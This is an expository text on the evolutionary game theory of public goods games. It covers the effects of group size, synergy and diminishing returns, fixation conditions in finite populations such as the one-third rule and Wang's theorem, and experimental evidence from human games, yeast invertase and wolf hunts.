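In the first column, larger groups hurt cooperators. The decline in the second column comes entirely from the population being finite; in an infinite population, the gap would be −0.4 at every group size. In the third column, group size has no effect because contributors get no share of their own contribution.

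The second column also shows that selection depends little on how much a group could earn by cooperating. With r/n at 0.6, each member would earn 2 in a group of five and 23 in a group of 40 if everyone cooperated. But when groups form at random, defectors have the same access to these gains as cooperators, so the gains do not favor cooperation.

The distinction between r and r/n matters for reports that large groups promote cooperation. In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) simulated players on a square lattice, where cooperators can form clusters, and found that cooperators survived at much lower returns per head (r/n) when groups were large. In two examples, cooperators died out at an r/n of 0.74 in groups of five and 0.24 in groups of 301, both close to the threshold for survival. The corresponding values of r are 3.7 and about 72, so cooperators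 in the large groups still needed a far larger multiplication factor to survive.

### Groups of varying size

Real groups are rarely all the same size. Peña (2012), in *Group-Size Diversity in Public Goods Games*, lists animals, from tuna to lions, that form many small groups and a few very large ones. His model assumes a well-mixed population in which cooperators and defectors are equally likely to join a group of any given size.

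Variation in group size makes no difference to the linear game if r and the average group size stay the same. Suppose half the groups are pairs and half have eight members. The average size is five, but 80% of individuals are in the groups of eight because those groups hold more people. With r = 3 in a very large population, the payoff gap is +0.5 in pairs and −0.625 in groups of eight. Weighted by the number of individuals, the average gap is −0.4, the same as in groups of five. The differences also cancel in a finite population, so the threshold still holds with the average group size in place of n.

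Variation in group size matters when returns are not linear. Suppose the first contributor adds a total benefit b to the pool, the second adds wb, the third w²b, and so on. In a group of n, a cooperator's expected payoff exceeds a defector's by (b/n)(1 − x + wx)^(n−1) − c, where x is the fraction of cooperators in the population. Weighting this difference by group size cancels the n in the denominator but leaves the exponent. The power is a convex function of n (its graph curves upwards), so by Jensen's inequality its average over a mixture of group sizes is higher than its value at the average size. Variation in group size therefore helps cooperators whether w is above or below 1.

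Variation in group size can have a large effect. With w = 0.5, b = 15 and c = 1, Peña's formulas give a stable mixture with 48% cooperators if every group has five members. If half the groups are pairs and half have eight members, the share of cooperators rises to 74%. With w = 1.5 and b = 1.5, cooperators must exceed a minimum share of the population before cooperation can spread, and the same change in group sizes lowers this minimum from 70% to 54%.

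Variation in group size can also reduce cooperation. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough to provide the whole benefit, variation raises cooperation when the cost of contributing is small compared with the benefit and reduces it when the cost is large. For an average group size of five, the effect reverses when the cost is about a fifth of the benefit. Peña and Nöldeke (2016) show more generally that greater variation in the group size that individuals experience promotes cooperation when the sequence of gains from cooperating is convex and inhibits it when the sequence is concave.

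When returns are nonlinear, increasing the size of all groups together can reduce cooperation in some cases and, in others, widen the range of starting points from which a population reaches a more cooperative outcome. This finding comes from Peña and Nöldeke's *Group size effects in social evolution* (2018), as summarised by Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (2019).

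### What experiments find

Most experiments on group size use the voluntary contribution mechanism, a version of the linear game in which players receive tokens and divide them between a private account and a group account. Unlike in the models, players can contribute any part of their tokens. They usually play several rounds in the same group.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) compared four group sizes at two returns per head. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) reports the average contributions as percentages of what players received. The table adds the values of r that these designs imply.

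| Group size | r, if r/n = 0.3 | Contribution | r, if r/n = 0.75 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 18% | 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 26% | 7.5 | 44% |
| 40 | 12 | 44% | 30 | 39% |
| 100 | 30 | 40% | 75 | 38% |

Groups of 40 and 100 contributed significantly more than groups of four at the low return, but the differences were not significant at the high return. The evolutionary model doesn't predict the increase or the level of contributions, since at a fixed r/n larger groups should contribute no more than smaller ones, and slightly less if the population is finite.

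The design varies both quantities, so the table also allows comparisons at the same r. With r = 3, contributions fall from 43% in groups of four to 26% in groups of 10, in line with the theory. With r = 30, they are nearly equal, at 39% in groups of 40 and 40% in groups of 100. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found a fall from 50% in groups of four with r/n = 0.75 to 29% in groups of 10 with r/n = 0.3. They concluded that larger groups provide public goods less efficiently when growth lowers the return to the individual.

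An experiment by Carpenter (2007) does not fit this pattern. Its groups re-formed at random every round, which makes it closer to a well-mixed population. Nosenzo and colleagues report that contributions at r = 3.75 were 50% in groups of five and 54% in groups of ten. But Carpenter's experiment had only 13 independent groups, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Nosenzo and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 364 students, who played 10 rounds in fixed groups. At r/n = 0.3, groups of four contributed 11% on average and groups of eight 23%. Groups of eight already contributed more in the first round (52%, against 40% for groups of four), but both sizes contributed less than 3% in the last round. At r/n = 0.75 the order reversed, with pairs contributing the most overall and groups of eight the least. Groups of two, three, four and eight all began at 71–77%,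 but contributions fell faster in larger groups, while pairs kept contributing at a fairly stable level until the last round.

Two opposing effects could produce this pattern. Players who care about others have more reason to contribute when more people benefit, and this effect can be largest when contributions would otherwise be low. But many people contribute only as long as others do, so one persistent free rider can lead a whole group to stop contributing. If a tenth of people never contributed, 19% of pairs would include at least one of them, compared with 57% of groups of eight. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (2019) adds that a player in a group of three or more cannot withhold contributions from a free rider without also harming the cooperators.

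Simple imitation explains these results poorly. Players saw only their own group's earnings, so they could imitate only members of that group. In the model, this means the group size n equaled the population size N. In all six treatments, a player who kept everything earned more than a full contributor by the same amount, so imitation should have worked against cooperation about equally in each. But pairs with a high return kept contributing for most of the game.

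### Single decisions and changing group sizes

When people play repeatedly, they react to each other, which makes the effect of group size harder to isolate. Barcelo and Capraro avoided this by having people recruited online decide only once. They held r/n at 0.5, so r was 2 in groups of four and 20 in groups of 40. Each participant could contribute up to 10 cents. The average contribution was 3.9 cents among the 62 participants in the small-group condition and 6.9 cents among the 66 in the large-group condition. In the small-group condition, 48% contributed nothing, compared with 21% in the large-group condition.

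In a second experiment, Barcelo and Capraro held the total benefit fixed. Cooperating cost 10 cents and gave the other members 30 cents to share. In pairs, 41% cooperated, compared with 26% in groups of 11, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). They infer that size itself reduces cooperation, and that larger groups cooperate more only if cooperation also becomes more valuable as the group grows.

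The evolutionary model predicts that larger groups will not increase contributions in the first experiment, where r/n is fixed, and that group size will have no effect in the second, where the total benefit is fixed. Theories of social preferences fit the results better. A player who gives some weight to everyone's total earnings has more reason to contribute in a larger group in the first experiment, but no reason to change in the second. A player who dislikes inequality should contribute the same amount in the first experiment as the group grows, and less in the second. A model with both motives predicts the direction of both results, but it has two free parameters.

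If the benefit stops growing beyond some number of contributions, medium-sized groups might cooperate most. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, found such a peak in a game where early contributions add more than late ones. Pereda and colleagues tested for the peak again by having the same people play in groups of different sizes. Contributing cost 10 points. The first 10 contributions in one treatment, or the first 20 in the other, each gave every member 5 points, and further contributions added nothing. Participants made one decision every two weeks and did not learn the results until the end.

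Of 200 volunteers, 107 completed the experiment. About half of them never cooperated and roughly a tenth always did. Cooperation rose slightly with group size, without a peak, and the point at which benefits stopped growing made no difference. The estimated odds that a person cooperated were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of five. Selective dropout is an unlikely explanation, because those who dropped out had cooperated about as much as those who stayed. But the sessions always ran from the largest groups to the smallest, so a gradual loss of willingness to cooperate over the four months would produce the same pattern as an effect of group size.

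### Why these experiments do not measure long-run frequencies

In all these experiments, contributing was costly to the contributor, so none crossed the threshold at which selection should begin to favour cooperation. Participants also arrived with habits and expectations from elsewhere. First-round contributions of 40–77% reflect those habits, whereas the long-run frequency of cooperation in the model does not depend on the starting point.

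Even if people behaved exactly as the model assumes, a single session of ten rounds would be too short to reliably show the effect of group size. Suppose a population of 100 starts with 40 cooperators, r is 3, β is 0.1, and each person reconsiders about 10 times. Selection would remove about five cooperators on average in groups of five and less than one in groups of three, but chance would typically move the number by about 15 in either direction. In the long run, the population would spend 1.5% of the time in full cooperation with groups of five and 45% with groups of three.

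## Synergy and diminishing returns in very large populations

In the linear game, the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors is constant, so in a very large population one of the two takes over. If the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute, the gap can change sign as cooperation spreads, which makes stable mixtures and tipping points possible. Both are easiest to see in an infinite population, where the replicator equation applies and chance has no effect.

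### The synergy factor

Hauert and colleagues describe the kind of curved returns that appeared earlier with groups of varying size. The first cooperator adds b/n to everyone's payoff, and each further one adds w times as much as the one before, where w is the synergy factor. In a group with k cooperators,

payoff of a defector = (b/n)(1 + w + w² + … + w^(k−1)) = (b/n)(1 − w^k)/(1 − w)

payoff of a cooperator = (b/n)(1 − w^k)/(1 − w) − c

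When w is 1, every contribution adds b/n and the game is linear, with b = rc. The running example has b = 3 and w = 1. A w above 1 means synergy, as with some enzymes, where the efficiency of the reaction rises faster than the enzyme concentration. A w below 1 means diminishing returns, which Hauert and colleagues call discounting, although it doesn't involve delay. For example, starving yeast cells may need the first food to survive, but more food is worth less and less until they are full.

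Consider a player with j cooperating co-players. Contributing adds (b/n)w^j to the player's own payoff and costs c, so the player gains (b/n)w^j − c by cooperating instead of defecting. The average gain depends on the average of w^j. Each of the n − 1 co-players cooperates with probability x, which multiplies the value of the contribution by w, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each co-player therefore contributes an average factor of 1 − x + wx, and

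f_C − f_D = (b/n)(1 − x + wx)^(n−1) − c

Setting this to zero and solving for x gives the mixed equilibrium:

x* = [1 − (cn/b)^(1/(n−1))]/(1 − w)

As x increases, the payoff gap always rises if w is above 1 and always falls if w is below 1, so there is at most one such equilibrium. It exists only if the formula gives a value between 0 and 1.

### Four possible outcomes

Since the gap moves in one direction, its values at the two ends determine the outcome. A rare cooperator among defectors is the only contributor in its group and gains b/n − c by contributing. When everyone else cooperates, a player who contributes is the last of n contributors and gains (b/n)w^(n−1) − c. Depending on the signs of these two gains, there are four outcomes, each with a familiar two-player counterpart:

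| Outcome | Condition | Two-player counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Defection wins | cn/b > 1 and cn/b > w^(n−1) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Coexistence | 1 > cn/b > w^(n−1) | Snowdrift game |
| Cooperation wins | cn/b < 1 and cn/b < w^(n−1) | By-product mutualism |
| Two stable outcomes | w^(n−1) > cn/b > 1 | Stag hunt |

Defection wins in the running example, where cn/b is 1.67 and w^(n−1) is 1, and in the usual laboratory game. Hauert and colleagues also cite a prisoner's dilemma that researchers found between strains of an RNA virus sharing a host cell. Later work showed that selection had changed the payoffs, so that cooperative and defecting strains coexisted.

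The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Cooperators and defectors therefore each do well when rare, which keeps both in the population.

Cooperation prevails when individuals gain more from their own contribution than they give up to make it, regardless of how many others contribute. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes yeast populations in which this can happen, depending on the resources needed to make a sugar-digesting enzyme and how much of the sugar the producer captures.

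Group hunting can have two stable outcomes. According to *Beneficial laggards*, about four to seven lions have to work together to encircle large or fast prey. A lion that tries this alone wastes its effort, but one that drops out of a group of the minimum size may miss a meal. A strict minimum number of cooperators is a more abrupt form of synergy than a constant w, and in groups larger than the minimum it can also produce stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors.

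### Three worked cases

The following table shows what a player in a group of five gains by contributing, with c = 1:

| Contributing co-players | b = 4, w = 1.3 | b = 4, w = 1.1 | b = 6, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 2 | +0.35 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| 3 | +0.76 | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| 4 | +1.28 | +0.17 | −0.51 |

With b = 4, a lone contributor gets back 0.8 of the 1 it contributes, so cooperation cannot spread from very low numbers. At w = 1.3, one other contributor is enough to make contributing worthwhile. The ratio cn/b is 1.25 and its fourth root is 1.057, so the tipping point x* is 0.057/0.3, or 19% cooperators. A population that starts with 15% cooperators loses them all, while one that starts with 25% ends up with only cooperators. At w = 1.1, contributing is worthwhile only if at least three co-players also contribute, and the tipping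 point rises to 57%. If w is below 1.057, there is no tipping point and defectors take over from any mixed starting point.

With b = 6 and w = 0.8, contributing raises a player's own payoff only if all their co-players defect. The population settles at 22% cooperators and returns to this mixture whether their share rises or falls. The social dilemma remains because, as Hauert and colleagues point out, everyone would earn more if all cooperated. Both types earn 1.0 on average at the equilibrium, compared with 3.03 under full cooperation. For cooperators to take over the whole population, w would have to exceed 0.955.

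In the running example, a lone contributor gets back only 0.6 of its contribution, so full cooperation becomes stable only once the synergy factor w exceeds 1.14. At w = 1.3, the tipping point is 45% cooperators. In a population of 100, chance can carry the population across a tipping point or eliminate one of two coexisting types, so these equilibria alone no longer determine the outcome.

### Group size enters twice

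Hauert and colleagues rewrite the boundary between outcomes as a critical group size:

n_c = 1 + log(cn/b)/log(w)

With diminishing returns and cn/b below 1, cooperation wins if n is below n_c, and the two types coexist if n is above it. With synergy and cn/b above 1, defection wins if n is below n_c, and there are two stable outcomes if n is above it. (The article's text reverses these last two cases, but its inequalities are correct.)

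The formula is easy to misread because n also appears on the right-hand side, in the ratio cn/b. For b = 6, w = 0.8 and n = 5, it gives 1.8. This would be the critical size if b shrank along with the group, so that b/n stayed at 1.2. If b stays at 6, members of a smaller group also get larger shares, and cooperation already wins in groups of three. The next table compares the two assumptions, again with c = 1:

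| Group size | Stable share of cooperators, w = 0.8, b = 6 | Stable share of cooperators, w = 0.8, b/n = 1.2 | Tipping point, w = 1.1, b = 4 | Tipping point, w = 1.1, b/n = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 44% | cooperation wins | defection wins |
| 5 | 22% | 22% | 57% | 57% |
| 7 | 0% | 15% | 98% | 38% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | defection wins | 25% |

In the columns with b/n fixed, larger groups have less cooperation in a stable mixture but a tipping point that is easier to reach, as Peña and Nöldeke (2018) found. Their result assumes that payoffs depend on the number of contributors but not directly on group size. Under this assumption, if the number of mixed equilibria stays the same, larger groups have a lower frequency of cooperators at each one, stable or unstable. At a given x, a larger group contains more contributors, so both diminishing returns and synergy set in at a lower frequency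 of cooperation.

Dividing a fixed benefit among more people makes each share smaller, which can strengthen or oppose the effect of w. With b = 4 and w = 1.1, the smaller shares matter more at first, and defection wins in groups of 8 to 14. From 15 members on, full cooperation is stable again, because w^(n−1) grows exponentially with n while cn/b grows only linearly. This reversal should be treated with caution, because a constant w above 1 is plausible only for small groups. In a group of 100, the last contributor would have to add about 12,500 times as much as the first.

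### A multiplication factor that depends on participation

Hauert and McAvoy bend the returns in a different way. In their model, the multiplication factor changes in equal steps from r₁ with one contributor to r_n when all n contribute:

r(k) = r₁ + (r_n − r₁)(k − 1)/(n − 1)

The pool, c × k × r(k), is then a quadratic function of the number of contributors. A player with j contributing co-players increases it by c[r₁ + 2j(r_n − r₁)/(n − 1)] and receives one nth of the increase. Since j averages (n − 1)x, the payoff gap and the mixed equilibrium are

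f_C − f_D = c[(r₁ + 2x(r_n − r₁))/n − 1]

x* = (n − r₁)/(2(r_n − r₁))

The same four outcomes follow. Full defection is stable if r₁ is below n, and full cooperation is stable if 2r_n − r₁ is above n.

Full cooperation can therefore be stable even if the multiplication factor never reaches the group size. Suppose that n = 5 and the factor rises linearly from 2 with one contributor to 4 with five, so that it averages 3 as in the running example. When all five contribute, each earns 3. A player who stops contributing saves 1 but lowers the factor for the other four contributions to 3.5, and so earns only 2.8. The tipping point is at 75% cooperators.

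To compare the two models, we can choose r₁ and r_n so that both models give the same pool when one player contributes and when all five do. Hauert and McAvoy's formula then gives equilibria of 15%, 57% and 25% for the three worked cases, compared with 19%, 57% and 22% in the model with constant w. For groups of five and moderate curvature, the exact shape of the curve has little effect on the equilibrium.

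The models differ when returns diminish steeply. With a constant w, every contribution adds at least a little to the pool, but in Hauert and McAvoy's model the pool can shrink as more people contribute. If the factor falls from 6 to 2 in a group of five, four contributions of 1 produce 12 but five produce 10. Such a decline may occur in some real cases, such as enzymes that do harm when cells produce too much.

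### More than one mixed equilibrium

Both models produce at most one mixed equilibrium because the gain from contributing only rises or only falls with the number of other contributors. In general, each contributor could add any amount. If d_j is the gain from contributing when j co-players contribute, the average payoff gap is

f_C − f_D = the sum over j from 0 to n − 1 of (n − 1 choose j) x^j (1 − x)^(n−1−j) d_j

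This is a polynomial in x of degree at most n − 1, so it can cross zero up to n − 1 times between 0 and 1. Groups of five can therefore have up to four mixed equilibria, which alternate between stable and unstable.

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show how to narrow down the number of mixed equilibria without solving the polynomial. We count the sign changes in the sequence of gains d₀, d₁, …, d_(n−1), ignoring zeros. The number of mixed equilibria equals this count or is smaller by an even number, counting twice any equilibrium where the payoff gap touches zero without crossing it. Full defection is stable if the first gain is negative, and full cooperation is stable if the last is positive. The counting rule follows from Descartes' rule of signs, because dividing the payoff gap by (1 − x)^(n−1) gives a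 polynomial in x/(1 − x) whose coefficients have the same signs as the gains.

If there is no sign change, one strategy wins. If there is exactly one sign change, there is exactly one mixed equilibrium. These two cases cover every benefit curve that bends in only one direction. Motro had already proved the result for such curves in 1991, in a paper that *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011) calls important but neglected.

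An S-shaped benefit curve, which first steepens and then flattens, can make the net gain from contributing change sign twice. Suppose that five successive contributors add 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 to everyone's payoff, and contributing costs 1. The net gains are then −0.6, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6. The population has a tipping point at 20% cooperators, above which it settles into a stable mixture with 80%. If the cost rises to 1.4, these two equilibria meet and disappear. At a cost of 1.5, the gains still change sign twice, but there is no mixed equilibrium and defection takes over. Archetti and Scheuring consider it usual for nonlinear public goods to have both a stable mixture and stable full defection, provided that contributing is not too costly.

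The gains can change sign more often without producing more equilibria, because random grouping averages over them. Suppose contributors are useful only in pairs, and each complete pair adds 3 to everyone's payoff. With a cost of 1, the gains are −1, 2, −1, 2 and −1, which change sign four times but give only two mixed equilibria, a tipping point at 12% and a stable mixture at 88%. Four equilibria, at about 19%, 41%, 59% and 81%, are possible if successive contributors add 1.38, 0.38, 1.72, 0.38 and 1.38. It is hard to think of a public good like this, and between the outermost equilibria the payoffs of contributors and non-contributors never differ by more than 0.02, so selection between them would be very weak.

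A mixture of different games is a more plausible source of several equilibria. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) let individuals play in groups of two sizes. If returns diminish in one size and increase in the other, there can be two mixed equilibria. Suppose three quarters of the games are between pairs with w = 0.3 and one quarter are in groups of three with w = 2, while b = 2.3 and c = 1 in both. Their equations give a stable mixture at 36% cooperators and a tipping point at 79%, above which cooperation takes over. If returns curve in the same direction in both group sizes, there is at most one mixed equilibrium, as in the simpler model.

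The same thing can happen when groups are equal in size but some have synergy and others diminishing returns. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) points out that a multiplication factor above the group size no longer guarantees full cooperation in such a population. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out the conditions in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*. If 80% of groups of five have w = 0.5, the rest have w = 1.5, and the first contribution is multiplied by 5.5, a population that starts with fewer than 85% cooperators settles at 8%. Jiang and colleagues then let cooperation make diminishing returns more common, for instance by straining a limited resource. The population can then reach a stable mixture or cycle between high and low cooperation, depending on how strong and how fast this feedback is.

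Interactions among defectors can have a similar effect. In a model by Hauert and colleagues, defectors compete with each other for the benefit, which lowers their payoffs when they are common. In groups of three, cooperators may then die out or coexist with a small minority of defectors, depending on the initial share of cooperators.

### Evidence from yeast

The best-known measurements come from *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009), by Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden. Yeast cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose outside the cell membrane. Gore and colleagues found that about 99% of these sugars diffuse away before the producing cell can take them up. They grew producers in well-mixed cultures with a mutant strain that makes no invertase. The mutants spread when they were rare. Over a wide range of conditions, the producers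 also spread when they were rare, so the two strains coexisted.

The explanation is that extra sugar has diminishing returns for growth. Gore and colleagues found that growth increased roughly with the sugar concentration raised to the power 0.15, so doubling the sugar speeds up growth by only about 11%. By the same formula, a cell with 1% of a given amount of sugar still grows about half as fast as it would with all of it. The 1% that a producer keeps therefore greatly increases its growth when there is hardly any other sugar, but has almost no effect when neighbouring producers supply plenty. As the model predicts, the experimenters could change the outcome by increasing how much cooperation slows a cell's growth or by adding glucose to the medium.

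This fits the coexistence case, but not every detail of the model with constant w. A culture contains so many cells that an equal share of one cell's product would be practically nothing. Producers survive because they have privileged access to a small part of what they make, which corresponds to b/n in the model. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* later supported this idea, reporting that producers spread when they keep more of their product.

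The laboratory experiments show that diminishing returns can maintain a mixture of producers and non-producers, but not that such mixtures are common in nature. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) examined 110 wild yeast strains and found that all produced invertase. The only variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar that had extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme. Differences between strains may therefore reflect how much sucrose their habitats contain.

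### Evidence from other public goods

In their review, Archetti and Scheuring say they know of no linear public goods except in experiments where the researchers set the payoffs. For example, the effect of an enzyme usually levels off as its concentration rises, and the curve can be S-shaped for enzymes with several interacting active sites. They also cite nonlinear benefits in cooperative hunting, nesting and breeding, and in the fruiting bodies of social amoebas.

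Wolves provide some of the more detailed field data. *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison* compares hunts for bison and elk. In small groups, each additional wolf raised the odds of capturing a bison by about 40% and an elk by 44%. Beyond a certain group size, additional wolves made no significant difference. These figures show diminishing returns to group size, but group size is the number of wolves present, not the number that made an effort. The figures also leave out the cost of hunting and each wolf's share of the meat, so we cannot use them to determine which of the four outcomes applies.

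Costs and benefits are hard to measure in other animals too. Sticklebacks often approach a predator in pairs to inspect it, and biologists long treated this as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Hauert and colleagues, experiments showed that a fish does best when only its partner approaches, next best when both approach, and worse when it approaches alone. The experiments did not show whether approaching alone is worse than neither fish approaching. If it is worse, the fish are in a prisoner's dilemma and defection wins, but if it is better, they are in a snowdrift game and both behaviours can persist.

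Most of the evidence on humans comes from games in which the experimenter chose the returns. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that most theoretical and laboratory studies of human cooperation have assumed benefits that rise in proportion to contributions. Such experiments can show how people respond to a given return curve, but not which curves they face in everyday life.

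## Synergy, thresholds and diminishing returns in finite populations

When returns are nonlinear, the two tests of whether cooperation succeeds in a finite population can give different results. Cooperation is advantageous if a lone cooperator has a probability above 1/N of taking over, and selection favours it if the population spends more time cooperating than defecting in the long run.

### Two ways of weighing the payoff gaps

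Both tests depend on the payoff gap f_C − f_D at every mixed composition, from 1 to N − 1 cooperators. A lone cooperator's fixation probability depends most on the gaps at low numbers of cooperators, because the factor γ_1 appears in all N − 1 products in the formula and γ_(N−1) only in the last. Under weak selection, the gap at i cooperators has weight N − i, and cooperation is advantageous if the weighted sum is positive. The long-run ranking depends on ρ_C/ρ_D, which contains every γ exactly once, so all gaps count equally.

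In a two-player game, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors changes linearly with the number of cooperators, i, so its weighted average equals its value at one particular number of cooperators. That number is (N + 1)/3 when the weights are N − i, and N/2 when the weights are equal. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if cooperators would earn more than defectors when there are about 34 cooperators, and selection favours cooperation if they would earn more when there are 50.

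The first of these results is the one-third rule of Nowak and colleagues. In a large population of size N with a tipping point, a lone mutant's chance of taking over is above 1/N if the tipping point is below one third. They applied the rule to tit-for-tat against constant defection in a repeated game. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets nothing. With m rounds, the tipping point is 1/(2m − 3), so tit-for-tat is advantageous in large populations if pairs play more than three rounds on average. The average must exceed 3.08 rounds in a population of 100, 6.75 in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

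A lone tit-for-tat player still earns less than the defectors around it. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed that a strategy is evolutionarily stable in a finite population of size N only if a lone mutant earns less than the residents and has a probability below 1/N of taking over. Constant defection meets the first condition but can fail the second. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that such cases exist at every finite population size, so a larger population does not guarantee that the infinite-population model gives the right answer.

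### The one-third rule for groups

Let d_k again be what a player gains by contributing when k co-players contribute. Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, extended the rule to large populations that play in groups, and Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, added the exact conditions for finite ones. For large N, the two conditions are

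cooperation is advantageous if n·d_0 + (n − 1)·d_1 + … + 1·d_(n−1) > 0

selection favours cooperation if d_0 + d_1 + … + d_(n−1) > 0

In groups of five, the first condition gives a sole contributor's gain five times the weight of the fifth contributor's gain. In groups of two (n = 2), it is the one-third rule.

Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, point out that the group condition no longer depends directly on where the equilibrium lies, because the payoff gap usually follows a curve. In the synergy model with groups of five, a lone cooperator is as likely to take over the population as a neutral mutant when the tipping point is at 36% cooperators if w is 1.3, and at 40% if w is 2. A steep rise in the gap at high cooperation offsets losses over a somewhat wider range below the tipping point.

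For public goods games, the exact condition for finite populations has a simple form. After we insert the payoffs, every pool k·r(k) has the same coefficient, N − n, and cooperation is advantageous under weak selection if

[1·r(1) + 2·r(2) + … + n·r(n)]/(1 + 2 + … + n) > n(N − 1)/(N − n)

The left side averages the multiplication factors, giving the factor for k contributors weight k. The right side is the threshold from the linear game, which is 5.21 in the running example.

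If the factor changes in equal steps from r(1) to r(n), as in the model of Hauert and McAvoy, this average is (r(1) + 2r(n))/3. They reached the same condition from an approximation for weak selection:

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (βc/2)·[(N − n)(2r(n) + r(1))/(3Nn) − (N − 1)/N]

The fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the bracket is positive. Multiplying by 3Nn/(N − n) gives

2r(n) + r(1) > 3n(N − 1)/(N − n)

In this model, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors changes linearly with the fraction of cooperators for any group size, so the one-third rule applies to groups without correction. Defection is then advantageous when 4r(n) − r(1) < 3n(N − 1)/(N − n).

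For groups of five in a population of 100, the right side of both conditions is 15.63. If the factor rises from 2 to 6, neither strategy is advantageous. At β = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0049 and a lone defector with probability 0.0011, both well below 0.01, because each strategy does badly when rare. If the factor falls from 8 to 4.5, both strategies are advantageous, with probabilities of 0.012 for a cooperator and 0.046 for a defector. (Hauert and McAvoy's text links these two situations to the wrong kinds of returns, but their inequalities give the results described here.)

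### Only the fully cooperating group counts

In the first of these examples cooperators rarely take over, but defectors do so even more rarely, and the population spends 82% of its time cooperating. Wang and colleagues proved a theorem that makes such rankings easy to find. Whatever the multiplication factor is in groups with one to n − 1 contributors, selection favours cooperation if

r(n) > n(N − 1)/(N − n)

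Only the multiplication factor in a group where everyone contributes matters. We can see why by taking one player in the running example and letting the number of cooperators among the 99 others take each value from 0 to 99 once. If we draw four co-players at random each time, the number of cooperators among them is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each number comes up 20 times on average over the 100 draws.

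A cooperator in a mixed population never faces 99 other cooperators, since the population would then be uniform. Leaving out that case removes one group with four cooperating co-players. For a defector, the missing case is the one with no cooperators at all, which removes one group with none. Over the 99 mixed compositions, the expected numbers of groups are therefore:

| Contributors in the group, including the player | Groups for a cooperator | Groups for a defector |
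|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 19 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 19 | – |

Cooperators and defectors are equally often in groups with one, two, three or four contributors, and everyone in such a group receives the same share of the pool. These shares cancel. What remains is the cooperator's 19 shares from full groups, each worth r(5)c, minus its 99 contributions. The general formula for the summed payoff gap is

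c[r(n)(N − n)/n − (N − 1)]

and the theorem follows when we set this above zero.

The large-population version also follows from Gokhale and Traulsen's condition that the gains d_k add up to more than zero. Each gain is the increase in every member's share from one more contribution, minus the cost c. The increases add up to the share when all n members contribute, r(n)c, and the costs add up to nc, so the condition becomes r(n) > n. Their exact condition for finite populations gives the same threshold as the theorem, so the result was implicit in their 2010 paper.

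Wang and colleagues derived the theorem for weak selection. With two strategies and rare, equally common mutations, the Fermi rule extends it to any selection intensity. Each γ is then exp[−β(f_C − f_D)], so multiplying them over all mixed compositions gives

ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(β × summed payoff gap)

Raising β makes the ratio more extreme but cannot move it from one side of 1 to the other.

The following games all have a factor of 6 in a full group but different factors in incomplete groups. All values are for N = 100 and β = 0.1.

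| Multiplication factor with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 contributors | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over | Time with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.019 | 0.0043 | 82% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.0049 | 0.0011 | 82% |
| 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 82% |

In the last game the tipping point is at 63% cooperators, so defection would win from most starting points in an infinite population. Selection still favours cooperation in a finite population, because cooperators' payoff advantage above the tipping point is much larger than their disadvantage below it.

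The theorem therefore describes shares of time, not how soon cooperation arrives. With one mutant per 100,000 updates, an all-defector population lasts about 5 million updates on average in the first game and over 200 million in the last. The difference comes from the number of mutants that die out before one takes over. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that in two-player games, a successful takeover takes equally long on average in either direction, whatever the payoffs.

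Wang and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations at β = 0.01. They compared a factor that changed in equal steps, one that followed an exponential curve, and one that jumped from 1.1 to a high value only when all five players contributed. Cooperation depended on r(5) in the same way in all three cases. At this low β, however, r(5) = 6 would raise the share of cooperation only from 50% to about 54%.

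### The three worked cases in a population of 100

In the synergy model, r(n) is (b/(nc))(1 + w + … + w^(n−1)). For the three cases from the previous section, again at β = 0.1, the next table compares both r(5) and the weighted average with the threshold of 5.21. The weighted average determines whether cooperation is advantageous under weak selection.

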